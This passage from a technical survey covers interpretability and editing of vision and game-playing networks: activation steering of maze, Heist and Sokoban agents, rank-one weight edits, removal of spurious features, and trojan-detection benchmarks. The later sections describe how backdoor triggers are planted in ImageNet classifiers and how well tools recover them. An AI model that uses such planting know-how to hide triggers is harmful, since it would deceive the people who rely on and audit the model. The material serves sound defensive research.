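c = a(with cheese) − a(without cheese)

The researchers then replaced the activations a with a + αc at every step. With α = −1, this exactly cancels the cheese's effect on the activations while the mouse is at the start. Elsewhere the cancellation is only approximate, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is.

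The approximation worked well. Over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size, by contrast, made the mouse move incoherently. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. Turner, who supervised the project, tried the method on other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in larger or smaller areas. It worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, though the result was ambiguous for the one trained with a 2×2 area.

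Adding the vector, however, had almost no effect, likely because the later layers respond to whether cheese is present, and the existing signal already indicates that it is. Suppose they compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where x is 1 at the cheese and 0 elsewhere. The result at the cheese is normally 1. Subtracting the cheese signal makes x = 0 and the result 0, but adding it makes x = 2 and leaves the result at 1. This can't be the full explanation, because in channel 55 an unnaturally large value attracted the mouse better than a normal one.

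Turner later made a second vector by subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the same maze with an extra corridor leading to the extreme top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner but subtracting it did nothing, the opposite of how the first vector behaved. Turner could not explain either asymmetry. Perhaps an edit can only remove a signal that is present or add one that is missing. That would fit both results, because the cheese was already in the maze and the extra corridor wasn't.

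The two vectors also worked together. Subtracting the first while adding the second made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

### A goal or a belief?

Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as representing one of the network's goals. A reader of the blog post asked why channel 55 counts as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is.

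The team's first answer was that a motivation is just whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese, and that any motivation will look like plain mechanism when examined closely. Their second was that different channels, such as 42 and 88, seem to start different computations, each favouring going to the cheese under slightly different conditions.

The first answer makes the dispute largely a matter of definition, and its definition is very broad. It also fits the yellow pixels in the input image, which attract the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese, but few people would call those pixels a goal. The second answer is more substantial, but a belief about location could also feed several computations.

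Most of the evidence favours the belief interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the vector stopped working when the cheese was in a different part of the maze. If it had encoded a general desire for cheese, it should have worked anywhere, and adding it should have made the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. Even the top-right vector may encode a belief, since the two mazes differed by a corridor.

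The distinction matters for control. The reader argued that changing a more capable agent's beliefs would not reliably determine what it does, because the same belief can lead to different actions depending on the agent's plans. The team member who replied agreed.

Another reader proposed subtracting the cheese at each layer in turn. At the input, this erases the cheese from the picture. It should keep working through the layers that interpret the picture and stop working where the network starts planning its moves. But it might also stop working because activations in later layers depend more on the mouse's position, which would make a vector recorded at the start a worse approximation.

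A better test would use a task in which the same belief calls for different actions. For example, researchers could train a network on mazes where the cheese is food if the walls are grey and a trap if they are red. They could then find the channels that track the cheese and write a large value at some square in a red maze. The mouse should avoid that square if the channels encode a belief, and go there if they encode a goal. Researchers can't separate the two in the original mazes, because reaching the cheese was always the right thing to do.

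### The pull towards the corner

A follow-up project looked for the pull towards the corner in the last convolutional layer of the same network. It began with two mazes that differed by one wall, so the route to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. The activations of channel 121 summed to more than 35 when the route led up, and to about 10 or less when the mazes were changed or rotated so that the route led elsewhere.

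In mazes with the cheese in its usual training area, a total above 30 meant that going up almost certainly led to the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, a high total often meant that going up led to the corner instead, but the mouse still went up about 95% of the time. Channel 73 did the same for moves to the right. When its activation was high at the decision square in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went right 98% of the time, but only about a third of those moves led towards the cheese.

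So the late channels seem to signal which way to go, and the final layers follow that signal even when it is wrong. To check this, the project put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes and set channel 121 to zero. The mouse reached the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40% with the channel unchanged.

This is good evidence that channel 121 pushes the mouse upwards. It is weaker evidence about the corner, because the mouse starts at the bottom left and rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so weakening any upward signal would help in those mazes. The result also doesn't explain why the channel responds to the route to the corner. Other channels contribute too. When the project zeroed 16 important ones in one maze, many action probabilities changed but the mouse still went to the cheese.

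### An agent with several targets

The maze network had only one rewarded object. In 2026, another project studied a game called Heist, in which an agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. Its network was smaller, with five convolutional layers.

In the network's later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four targets, at different strengths. Sparse autoencoders trained on two of these layers didn't separate the targets either. But the first layer contained some specialised detectors, including five channels that could each identify the blue key with over 90% accuracy, so the sharing began after that layer.

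The researchers then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one target in each arm. Normally it took the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one late layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time.

It is surprising that such a crude edit worked. Adding a constant may lead the agent to the green key by making the activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone. Many activations in that layer were strongly negative at the start of a game and rose as the agent collected things. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 to −0.8. This explanation doesn't cover why subtracting leads to the red key. In an earlier layer, adding only 0.3 led to the red key, so an investigator can't easily predict which offset will lead the agent to which target.

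The negative values lay along the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. The researchers think these values suppress future targets until the agent is due to visit them. To test this, they set the activations covering three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent always went to the fourth. It avoided the edited arms even when the researchers swapped the targets around, so the edit acted on regions of the maze rather than on particular targets.

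However, this result is hard to explain as suppression. If negative values suppress a target, removing them should make that arm more attractive, but the agent stayed away. The values seem more like a mark that a region is still worth visiting. Whichever interpretation is right, the zeroing experiment is more convincing than most of the project's other edits because zero is within the normal range of these activations, whereas attracting the agent by changing a single position usually took values above the 99.9th percentile.

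The project studied one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, and the details of individual channels changed as training went on. Still, it shows that the approach used with the cheese channels does not work in every network. The project also reported that steering with difference vectors, which had worked well in the maze, was far less effective in this network.

An alternative is to build game-playing networks that are easier to trace. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) replaced the ReLU layers with bilinear ones, which multiply two linear functions of the input. The resulting networks performed as well as the originals on several games, including Maze and Heist.

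### A network that stores its plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains a much larger part of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it carries some activations over from one move to the next. It has three convolutional layers of 32 channels each and runs through them three times before every move.

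Each of the 96 channels has a map the same size as the 10×10 board. The researchers found that 59 of them store planned moves, and called these *path channels*. In a "box right" channel, a high activation at a square means the player will push a box right when it is there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves further ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done.

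To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, but let the network recompute those channels from the current picture. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3% when they did it to 37 random path channels.

They also edited channels to make the player take a different action, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves:

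| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied to the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Planned box moves | 86.3% |
| Planned player moves | 53.2% |
| Box moves, using a probe's direction | 82.5% |
| Player moves, using a probe's direction | 20.7% |

The first two rows are the least surprising, because those channels come just before the output, so editing them is close to choosing the action directly. The 86.3% for planned box moves is better evidence that the network follows its stored plan. Planned player moves scored lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

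The probes come from an earlier paper on the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

### How the plan grows

Because the plan is visible in the channels, the researchers could read how the network builds it from the weights between them. A simplified version works on a single row of five squares, with a box at the left end and a target at the right. The picture of the board first activates the "box right" channel at both ends:

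1 0 0 0 1

One part of the filter copies an activation to the next square on the right, and another part copies it to the left. The next two steps give:

1 1 0 1 1
1 1 1 1 1

The plan now connects the box to the target. Other filters copy activations into channels for different directions, which lets the path turn corners. Walls produce negative values, which the same filters spread back along a blocked path, erasing it. When two routes compete, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until one dominates.

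Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by interfering with them. In one level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They then examined cases across 512 levels where a planned move had faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the move 85% of the time in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones. The rate may be lower in short-term channels because negative values there also serve other purposes, such as selecting between routes.

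In another experiment, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network selected the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route, it selected the shorter one. The network therefore seems to select whichever route connects first, which in normal play is usually the shortest.

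This understanding also helped with levels larger than those in training, where long plans faded before they could connect. Multiplying the weights that carry the plan by 1.2 let the network solve a type of zigzag level as large as 25×25, up from 15×15. Much larger factors could make the plan chaotic.

This network was easier to understand than the maze-solver, partly because each activation corresponds to a board square, apart from a shift of a square or two that the researchers could correct. It is also easier to check what a path channel means, because an investigator can let the game continue and see whether the predicted push happens. This let the researchers automatically label channels in four more networks trained from different random starts, which had similar channels and filters.

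21 of the 96 channels still have no clear label. The researchers can't explain what makes the network switch from one box to another partway through a plan, or why moving an obstacle or the player by one square can change the plan for no good reason. The work also doesn't settle the question about goals and beliefs. Editing a path changes how the player tries to solve the level, and according to *Searching for Goals*, the game makes it infeasible to redirect the agent to a different goal.

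### Choosing an edit and noticing when it fails

In the maze and Heist networks, the middle layers were usually a good place to change the target. In Heist, a probe could identify the current target with 99.3% accuracy in the third convolutional layer, while the direction of the next move was easier to decode in later layers. Editing too late a layer is likely to change the agent's direction instead of its destination, as zeroing channel 121 did. But edits to send the Heist agent to the gem worked best in the first layer, where they succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 3% in the fourth, so several layers are worth trying.

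A sensible starting size for the edit is the value the channel takes on real inputs. Larger values may help, as they did with channel 55, but only up to a point. In one maze, the mouse still behaved fairly sensibly with ten times the top-right vector, but its actions became nonsense at twenty times. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), which steers a simpler, non-convolutional network in a grid world, fixes the layers in advance and chooses the strength using only validation data. The same rule would suit convolutional networks, because a strength tuned on one maze may not work on others.

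Spreading an edit over several channels also seems better than making a large edit to one. Writing +1.0 into all eleven cheese channels worked better than writing +5.5 into channel 55, and it kept each value closer to normal. But the extra channels have to carry the same signal. Channel 42 also tracked the cheese's position, but editing it affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

A failed edit can look like a success if the mouse was going to the target anyway, so investigators should first compare the edited network with the unedited one. A random edit of the same size shows whether any large disturbance would have had the same effect. Where possible, investigators should also make the real change, such as moving the cheese, to see how much of its effect the edit reproduces. Targets should include squares far from the mouse's usual route, because averages over easy squares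 hide the failures.

When Turner took a top-right vector from a small maze and added it to the network's activations in a larger one, the mouse navigated competently to the middle instead of the top right. Smooth, purposeful movement is therefore not enough to show that an edit had its intended effect.

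## Changing the weights

Unlike steering, changing the weights makes an edit permanent, so everyone who uses the network gets the new behaviour and any damage the edit causes. People mostly edit weights either to make a classifier treat something unfamiliar like something it knows, or to stop it relying on a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means.

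### A layer as a store of keys and values

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, adapted a method that David Bau and others developed for image generators. The method treats the activations entering a layer at one position as a *key* k, which the weights W turn into a *value* v = Wk.

Suppose a classifier fails on cars with wooden wheels. An editor takes a photograph of an ordinary car, makes a copy with wooden wheels and runs the network on both. The key k\* is what enters the layer at the wooden wheel, and the value v\* is what leaves it at the ordinary one. The new weights W′ should satisfy W′k\* = v\* and change the outputs for other keys as little as possible. For a purely linear layer, the change with the smallest total squared effect on those other keys is

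W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over a large set of keys, so it records which keys are common. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has *rank one* and can move outputs only along the direction Λ. The output for another key k moves by Λ times k\*ᵀC⁻¹k.

With two channels, let W and C both be the identity matrix, and send the key (1, 0) to (0, 1). Then Λ = (−1, 1), and W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited one, so its output moves too:

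| Key | Output before | After, C = identity | After, if (0.6, 0.8) is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |

The last column adds nine copies of the key (0.6, 0.8) to C. The edit now barely disturbs that key, but it badly disturbs (0, 1), which it previously did not affect. Protecting common keys can therefore shift the damage to rare ones, and average accuracy may not reveal it.

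Real layers also include a ReLU, so Santurkar and colleagues find Λ by gradient descent. They also replace k\* with the main direction of the keys across all the positions the wheel covers. The edit needs no class labels, and it applies wherever a wooden wheel appears because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere. In a ResNet, the shortcut around a block can weaken or cancel an edit made inside it, so they edit only the last layer of a block and count the shortcut as part of its output.

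### Snowy roads and paper labels

To help a VGG network recognise vehicles on snow, Santurkar and colleagues took one photograph of a police van and replaced the road with snow texture. They used this image to edit the network's weights so that it mapped "snowy road" to "road". They tested the network on about 130 real photographs from seven other classes, including school buses and fire trucks. The edit reduced errors in several classes, while fine-tuning on the same image did not help.

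An edit like this could harm classes for which snow matters, such as "ski". On the 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images.

In another test, a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made CLIP's ResNet-50 classify teapots and mugs as iPods. Using one example to map the written word to blank paper corrected every error. Fine-tuning many layers corrected most of them. But the network then associated the word with teapots, the class in the training example, and recognised fewer real iPods.

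Santurkar and colleagues also ran a much larger test, using software to find things such as wheels and roads in photographs and restyle them as wood, snow or graffiti. They scored each edit by

errors corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

counting only images that the network had classified correctly before the restyling. With three examples from one class, editing often cut errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning helped the class in the examples but usually caused more errors than it fixed elsewhere. Letting the edit change the weights freely, instead of by a rank-one matrix, made it much less effective, probably because it overfitted the few examples.

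This comparison was slightly uneven. Fine-tuning used only restyled images and their label, so it could reduce its loss by making the network predict "car" more often. The edit used pairs of images, before and after restyling. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one layer of a VGG network on the same pairs, training it to produce similar activations for both images. The rank-one edit still harmed accuracy less on blurred and otherwise corrupted ImageNet photographs.

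Choosing which layer to edit is harder. Santurkar and colleagues got better results in deeper layers, but Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* that no layer was always best. For each layer, they estimate how much its activations contribute to the difference in the network's output between a corrupted image and a clean copy, and how much of that contribution a rank-one edit could change. They edit the layer with the highest score, then recalculate and repeat until the difference is small enough or overall accuracy has dropped too far.

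### Three ways to remove a spurious feature

Anyone editing a network should check which classes depend on a feature before removing it. When Santurkar and colleagues restyled the grass in photographs, a VGG network's accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25%, but its accuracy on collies did not change. Restyling trees lowered accuracy on three-toed sloths by more than 30% in a ResNet-50 but by less than 5% in a VGG network, so an edit that is useful in one network may be pointless in another.

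*Projection* deletes the feature's direction from the activations. Christopher Anders and colleagues introduced this approach in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). Projection uses the earlier formula for ablating a direction v of length 1, but applies it permanently to every image and sets the strength along v to its average over images without the feature. If the next layer is linear, changing its weights from W to W − (Wv)vᵀ and adjusting its bias gives the same result, so projection is also a rank-one edit.

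A *gradient penalty* leaves the activations alone and trains the later layers not to respond to the feature. The method in *From Hope to Safety* (2023) fine-tunes the network on

loss = classification loss + λ(∇h(a) · v)²

where h(a) is a class score. The term in brackets is the same sensitivity whose sign TCAV counts. Both methods depend on having an accurate v. Pahde and colleagues used this penalty for the timestamp repair described earlier, in which one way of computing v worked far better than the other.

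*Last-layer retraining* assumes that the network already detects the right features but gives too much weight to a wrong one in its final scores. Suppose a hospital's slides are mostly purple and mostly show tumours, and the final layer computes "tumour" as 1 × (abnormal cells) + 3 × (purple). An editor retrains only those two weights, using equal numbers of slides for each of the four combinations of colour (purple or pink) and label (tumour or no tumour). Colour no longer predicts the label, so its weight should shrink. This method needs no direction v, but the rarest combination limits the size of the balanced set. If only eight pink slides show tumours, the editor can use only 32 slides in all.

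### Accuracy on the worst-served group

Average accuracy hides reliance on a spurious feature, because the feature gives the right answer for most images. Researchers therefore group the test images by class and by whether the feature is present, and report accuracy on the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training reached 90.7% accuracy on average but only 64.9% on the worst group. When the background always matched the bird in training, worst-group accuracy was 46.4%.

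*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared repairs to ResNet-18 networks in nine tests. Most of the networks were trained on 800 images, with only eight in each rare group. The spurious features were the hospital's colour cast in tissue slides, the size of ovarian follicles, gender when classifying blond hair, a watermark when classifying smiles, and the background in synthetic pictures of squares.

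The study also tested two other methods. Group DRO retrains the whole network, giving more weight to groups with high losses. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) makes new training images. An image generator alters each photograph until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the true class changed too. If it did not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

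The worst-group accuracies (%) include:

| Test | Before | Last layer | Projection | Penalty | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, two rare groups | 9.2 | 23.0 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Tumours, one rare group | 42.1 | 60.5 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Blond hair, two rare groups | 38.2 | 35.8 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
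| Smiling, one rare group | 1.0 | 1.5 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 84.4 |
| Average of all nine tests | 22 | 36 | 48 | 61 | 48 | 63 |

No method was best in every test. CFKD had the best average but reduced performance on the worst-performing group in one of the tumour tests, and the researchers could not explain this by inspecting the generated images. One of the researchers had also helped to develop CFKD.

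The test put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage because it reused images from the original training set, whereas the method's inventors recommend using images the network has never seen. The networks already classified most of the reused images correctly, so there was little error left to learn from. The follicle test had 93 images per group, and the network initially got only 81.6% of them right. Last-layer retraining had the best worst-group score on that test.

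The rare groups were so small that even choosing the settings was difficult. Most tests had two validation images in each rare group, so accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In one hair test, projection worked best in a middle layer but scored best on the validation images in the first. An editor who tries hundreds of settings on so few images may pick one that scored well by chance.

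Most of these methods also need someone to label which images contain the spurious feature. For one rare group, only 20% of the labels inferred from clusters of heatmaps were right. Repairing a network with bad labels can make it less accurate. In the follicle test, the penalty raised the average accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with the inferred ones.

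### Removing a shortcut from a skin classifier

Yang and colleagues used rank-one edits to remove spurious features, taking the key from an image with the feature and the value from a cleaned copy. They argue that this is easier than teaching a network something new, because the network already learned to process the clean image during training.

They tested this on a classifier for skin lesions. Coloured patches appear in some photographs of benign lesions but not malignant ones, so the network had learned to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. They cleaned each image by covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the photograph.

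| Method | Overall accuracy | Without patches | With patches | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
| Rank-one edits with 10 cleaned images | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

The three networks have nearly the same overall accuracy. The edits closed the gap, almost entirely by lowering accuracy on images with patches. They removed the shortcut but did not make the network better at recognising benign lesions without a patch, which would probably require more training.

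### How edits cause damage

An edit can harm a useful feature whose direction overlaps with the unwanted one. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump. Striped hurdles resemble zebra stripes, so removing the hurdle feature for every image could make it harder to tell zebras from horses. Some overlap is unavoidable if features share channels, as in the earlier example of three features in two channels.

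A badly chosen set of examples can create the same problem even if the network represents the features separately. Suppose one channel measures abnormal cells, another measures purple, and the "tumour" score is their sum. If most of the purple example slides also show tumours, the estimated direction for "purple" might be (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Setting the strength along this direction to zero lowers the score for a purple slide without a tumour from 1 to −0.12, as intended, but it also lowers the score for a pink slide with a tumour from 1 to 0.16. An editor can reduce this risk by computing the direction from slides of a single class.

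Yang and colleagues added a spurious pattern to one class of small photographs. Projection made accuracy on that class nearly equal with and without the pattern, but it lowered both to about 17%, when accuracy on the clean images had been 94%. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 88.3%, because most of the damage was to one of the ten classes.

An edit can also leave much of the feature in place. Bareeva and colleagues added light reflections to pictures of skin and measured how the activations changed in a ResNet-18. A direction estimated from ordinary dataset images had a cosine similarity of only 0.469 with the measured change. If a change of length 1 has that similarity to v, projecting out v leaves a remainder of length √(1 − 0.469²) ≈ 0.88. Later layers might ignore that remainder, but an editor can't assume they will. Estimating the direction from matched pairs of images raised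 the similarity to 0.617, which would still leave a remainder of length 0.79.

Learned dictionaries don't necessarily solve this. An undated blog post, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Foundation Models Support the Lofty Goals*, describes a pathology model that partly relied on a known spurious variable, although no entry in its sparse autoencoder correlated with that variable. Blocking other unwanted entries lowered overall performance. This is one team's informal account, and the post doesn't say whether the model was convolutional. Still, it shows that a feature can affect the output without having an entry to switch off.

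Retraining can also bring a deleted feature back. If someone projects out a direction and then trains the earlier layers, they may learn to encode the same feature in another direction. The *Reproducibility study* therefore recommends freezing those layers.

Bareeva and colleagues apply projection only when it seems necessary, for example when a detector finds the artifact or when the network predicts a class associated with it. The hurdle correction would then apply to images classified as horses but not to those classified as zebras. In tests on synthetic birds and real skin lesions, this reduced the damage from projection while keeping reliance on the artifacts low. But at least part of the network has to run a second time, and if the detector misses an artifact, it goes uncorrected.

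Another compromise is to apply only part of a weight edit. Brown and colleagues use

(1 − α)W + αW′

where α runs from 0 (the original weights) to 1 (the edited ones). As α increased, accuracy on the edited task generally rose and ImageNet accuracy generally fell, so an editor can choose how much of one to trade for the other.

### Editing or retraining on better data?

An internal edit is usually faster. Santurkar and colleagues took a little over a minute per edit. In the *Reproducibility study*, computing a direction typically took seconds, and the fine-tuning after projection usually took one or two minutes. The penalty made each pass through the data 10–100% slower and sometimes needed more than 200 passes. Group DRO sometimes needed over 1,000, though on these small datasets that still took less than two hours.

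CFKD required the most work. It involved training an image generator and then making four altered versions of every image, or about 4,000 for a typical test. In a hospital, an expert would have to judge them all. The study instead used a second network, trained on balanced data, as the teacher, so CFKD also drew on information unavailable to the other methods.

Even so, CFKD averaged 63% accuracy on the worst group, against 36% for last-layer retraining, although its final step also trained only the last layer. Most of the difference therefore probably came from the training images. The result also suggests that the earlier layers often contained the information needed for the right answer, and that eight images per group were too few to teach the last layer to use it.

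In Yang and colleagues' tests, which used very few images, editing suppressed a *trojan* better than fine-tuning did. A trojan is a planted flaw that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appears. In a network trained on ImageNet, the trigger worked 87.2% of the time before repair and 21.9% after fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images. Rank-one edits cut the rate to 1.6% with one cleaned image and 0.12% with 20. Overall accuracy was 68.4% after fine-tuning, 66.8% after editing with one image and 68.8% after editing with 20.

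Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on at most 20 images, and the *Reproducibility study* deliberately kept data scarce, so these 2026 comparisons don't show that editing beats retraining on a large, carefully collected dataset. The features they tested also differed in how easily they could be removed from an image. Someone can cover a coloured patch by hand, but can't easily remove every sign of gender from a face. In the hair test with two rare groups, projection raised worst-group accuracy only from 38.2% to 38.8%.

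A rank-one edit is therefore a sensible first attempt for a small, visible artifact. Last-layer retraining is also simple enough to try if each group has around a hundred new images. For a diffuse feature such as gender, better data is probably worth the effort, although the penalty also did well in the hair tests.

### What to measure after an edit

Anyone who edits a network should first report the effect on the *target cases*, such as the share of new photographs of vehicles on snow that the network now classifies correctly. For a spurious feature, they should report accuracy for each group, because the skin classifier's overall accuracy would have revealed neither the problem nor the repair.

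*Unrelated cases* also need more than one average. They should include classes that resemble the target and images in which the edited feature is useful, such as ski slopes after an edit to snow. Small samples also make the measured loss uncertain. Losing three of 246 images is a loss of 1.2%, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 3.5%.

*New forms of the same feature* show whether the edit changed a general rule or only the response to its examples. Santurkar and colleagues tested wheels with wood textures that they had not used for the edit. Brown and colleagues go further and test images with blur, noise or other corruptions, using two measures:

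change on the original task = accuracy of the edited network on corrupted ordinary images − accuracy of the unedited network on the same images

change on the edited task = accuracy of the edited network on corrupted target images − its accuracy on uncorrupted target images

Both were generally negative for the methods they tested. The second is harder to interpret because blur would also lower an unedited network's accuracy. Anyone who edits a network should therefore also report the unedited network's accuracy on the corrupted target images.

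One of Yang and colleagues' trojan experiments comes close to a complete report. They trained a network with triggers in several positions, then edited it using a single image with the trigger at the bottom right:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger works, bottom right | 99.7% | 6.4% |
| Trigger works, top left | 99.6% | 9.2% |
| Trigger works, centre | 99.8% | 9.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 91.2% | 90.9% |

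The edit also worked well, though not perfectly, when the trigger was in other positions. But the network had learned the trigger in all these positions during training, so a stricter test would also change the trigger's shape or colour.

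## Judging the tools by planted flaws and by how much they explain

Yang and colleagues knew what their trigger looked like before they removed it. Someone checking an unfamiliar network usually doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. A useful tool should therefore reveal flaws that its user didn't suspect. How much of the network the tool explains also matters, because a flaw could be in an unexplained part.

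### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

Natural flaws make a poor test because nobody has a complete list of them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, got around this by planting their own. They altered a small share of ImageNet's training images and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the result, which taught it twelve trojans of three kinds:

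| Kind | Trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley face turns anything into a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin turns anything into "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that happens to be in the photograph | A fork turns anything into a "cicada" | 31–43% |

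Altering one image in 3,000 was enough to plant a patch or style trojan. Half of these trojans worked on only one class. For example, a green star made the network label wallets, but nothing else, as orangutans. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test set would have shown little sign of the trojans.

The first test was easy because it supplied photographs that already contained the trigger. *Attribution methods* draw a heatmap of the pixels that most affected an answer, so they can only help someone who already has such a photograph. Casper's team tried 16 of these methods on the ResNet-50 and a 19-layer VGG network, using 100 photographs with patches, and measured how well each heatmap correlated with the patch's true location. Their baseline was a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in the photograph without using the network.

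Only one method, *occlusion*, consistently beat the edge detector. It covers one part of the photograph at a time and records how much the class score changes. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

The scoring is a little harsh. If the network needed only a quarter of the smiley face, a perfect heatmap would cover just that quarter, and its correlation with the whole patch would be about 0.48. But an edge detector has no information about the network, so a method that can't beat it is of little use for finding this kind of flaw.

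### Can people recognise the trigger?

*Synthesis methods* need no photograph of the trigger because they build images from scratch. These images push the network towards a chosen class, in the hope that the trigger will appear in them. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods. Four were versions of feature visualization, and a fifth, TABOR, was designed to recover trojan triggers. The sixth optimises a small patch that changes the network's output wherever the patch appears in an image. The seventh, *robust feature-level adversaries*, also produces patches, but does so by adjusting the activations of an image generator, which makes them look more like real objects.

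They also added two variants of the seventh method. One fine-tunes the generator to produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches 265,457 pieces of real photographs for those that produce activations similar to those from the synthetic patches.

For each trojan, 100 people looked at ten images from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools. Guessing would give 12.5%. The average scores, in per cent, were:

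| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| The same, with a fine-tuned generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Best version of feature visualization | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Optimised patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |

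No tool helped people get even half the answers right, although they only had to pick from a list. The slight advantage of combining all nine tools was not statistically significant.

Each tool's results varied widely from one trojan to another. If people had always seen the images from the best tool for each trojan, an average of 89% would have identified the eight patch and natural-feature trojans, with at least 69% identifying each one. But nobody would know in advance which tool was best. Robust feature-level adversaries let 98% of people identify the fork, while the variant with a fine-tuned generator let only 1% do so. For a strawberry patch, the variant did better, with 69% against 10%.

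All the tools did badly on style trojans. Several of them can only make patches, while a style changes the whole photograph. TABOR had the best average on these trojans, perhaps because Casper's team had adjusted it to alter the whole image.

Visualising channels inside the network didn't improve the results either. The team picked the ten channels in the second-to-last layer that most raised the score of the trojan's target class, and visualised each one. People identified 24% of the triggers this way, compared with 37% when the same technique visualised the class score directly. The team suggests that a trigger's encoding is usually spread over several channels, and that many of the ten channels had little to do with the trigger.

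The team also tried replacing the human participants with CLIP, which ranked the tools very differently. With robust feature-level adversaries, the single tool that worked best for people, CLIP's average confidence in the correct trigger was only 6%. Its highest average confidence, 21%, came with a version of feature visualization on which people did no better than chance.

### The 2024 competition

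Casper's laboratory then offered $4,000 for the best new method that beat the 49% record. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, it also put up $1,000 for each of four more natural-feature trojans, whose triggers it had kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe four of the entries:

| Entry | Method | Rank | Secret trojans found |
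|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Fine-tunes an image generator to make patches, guided by differences between the trojaned network and a clean one | 1 (new record) | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Optimises a trigger, describes it in words with CLIP, then redraws it with an image generator | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Measures how strongly a class responds to concepts given as words | 3 | 4 of 4 |
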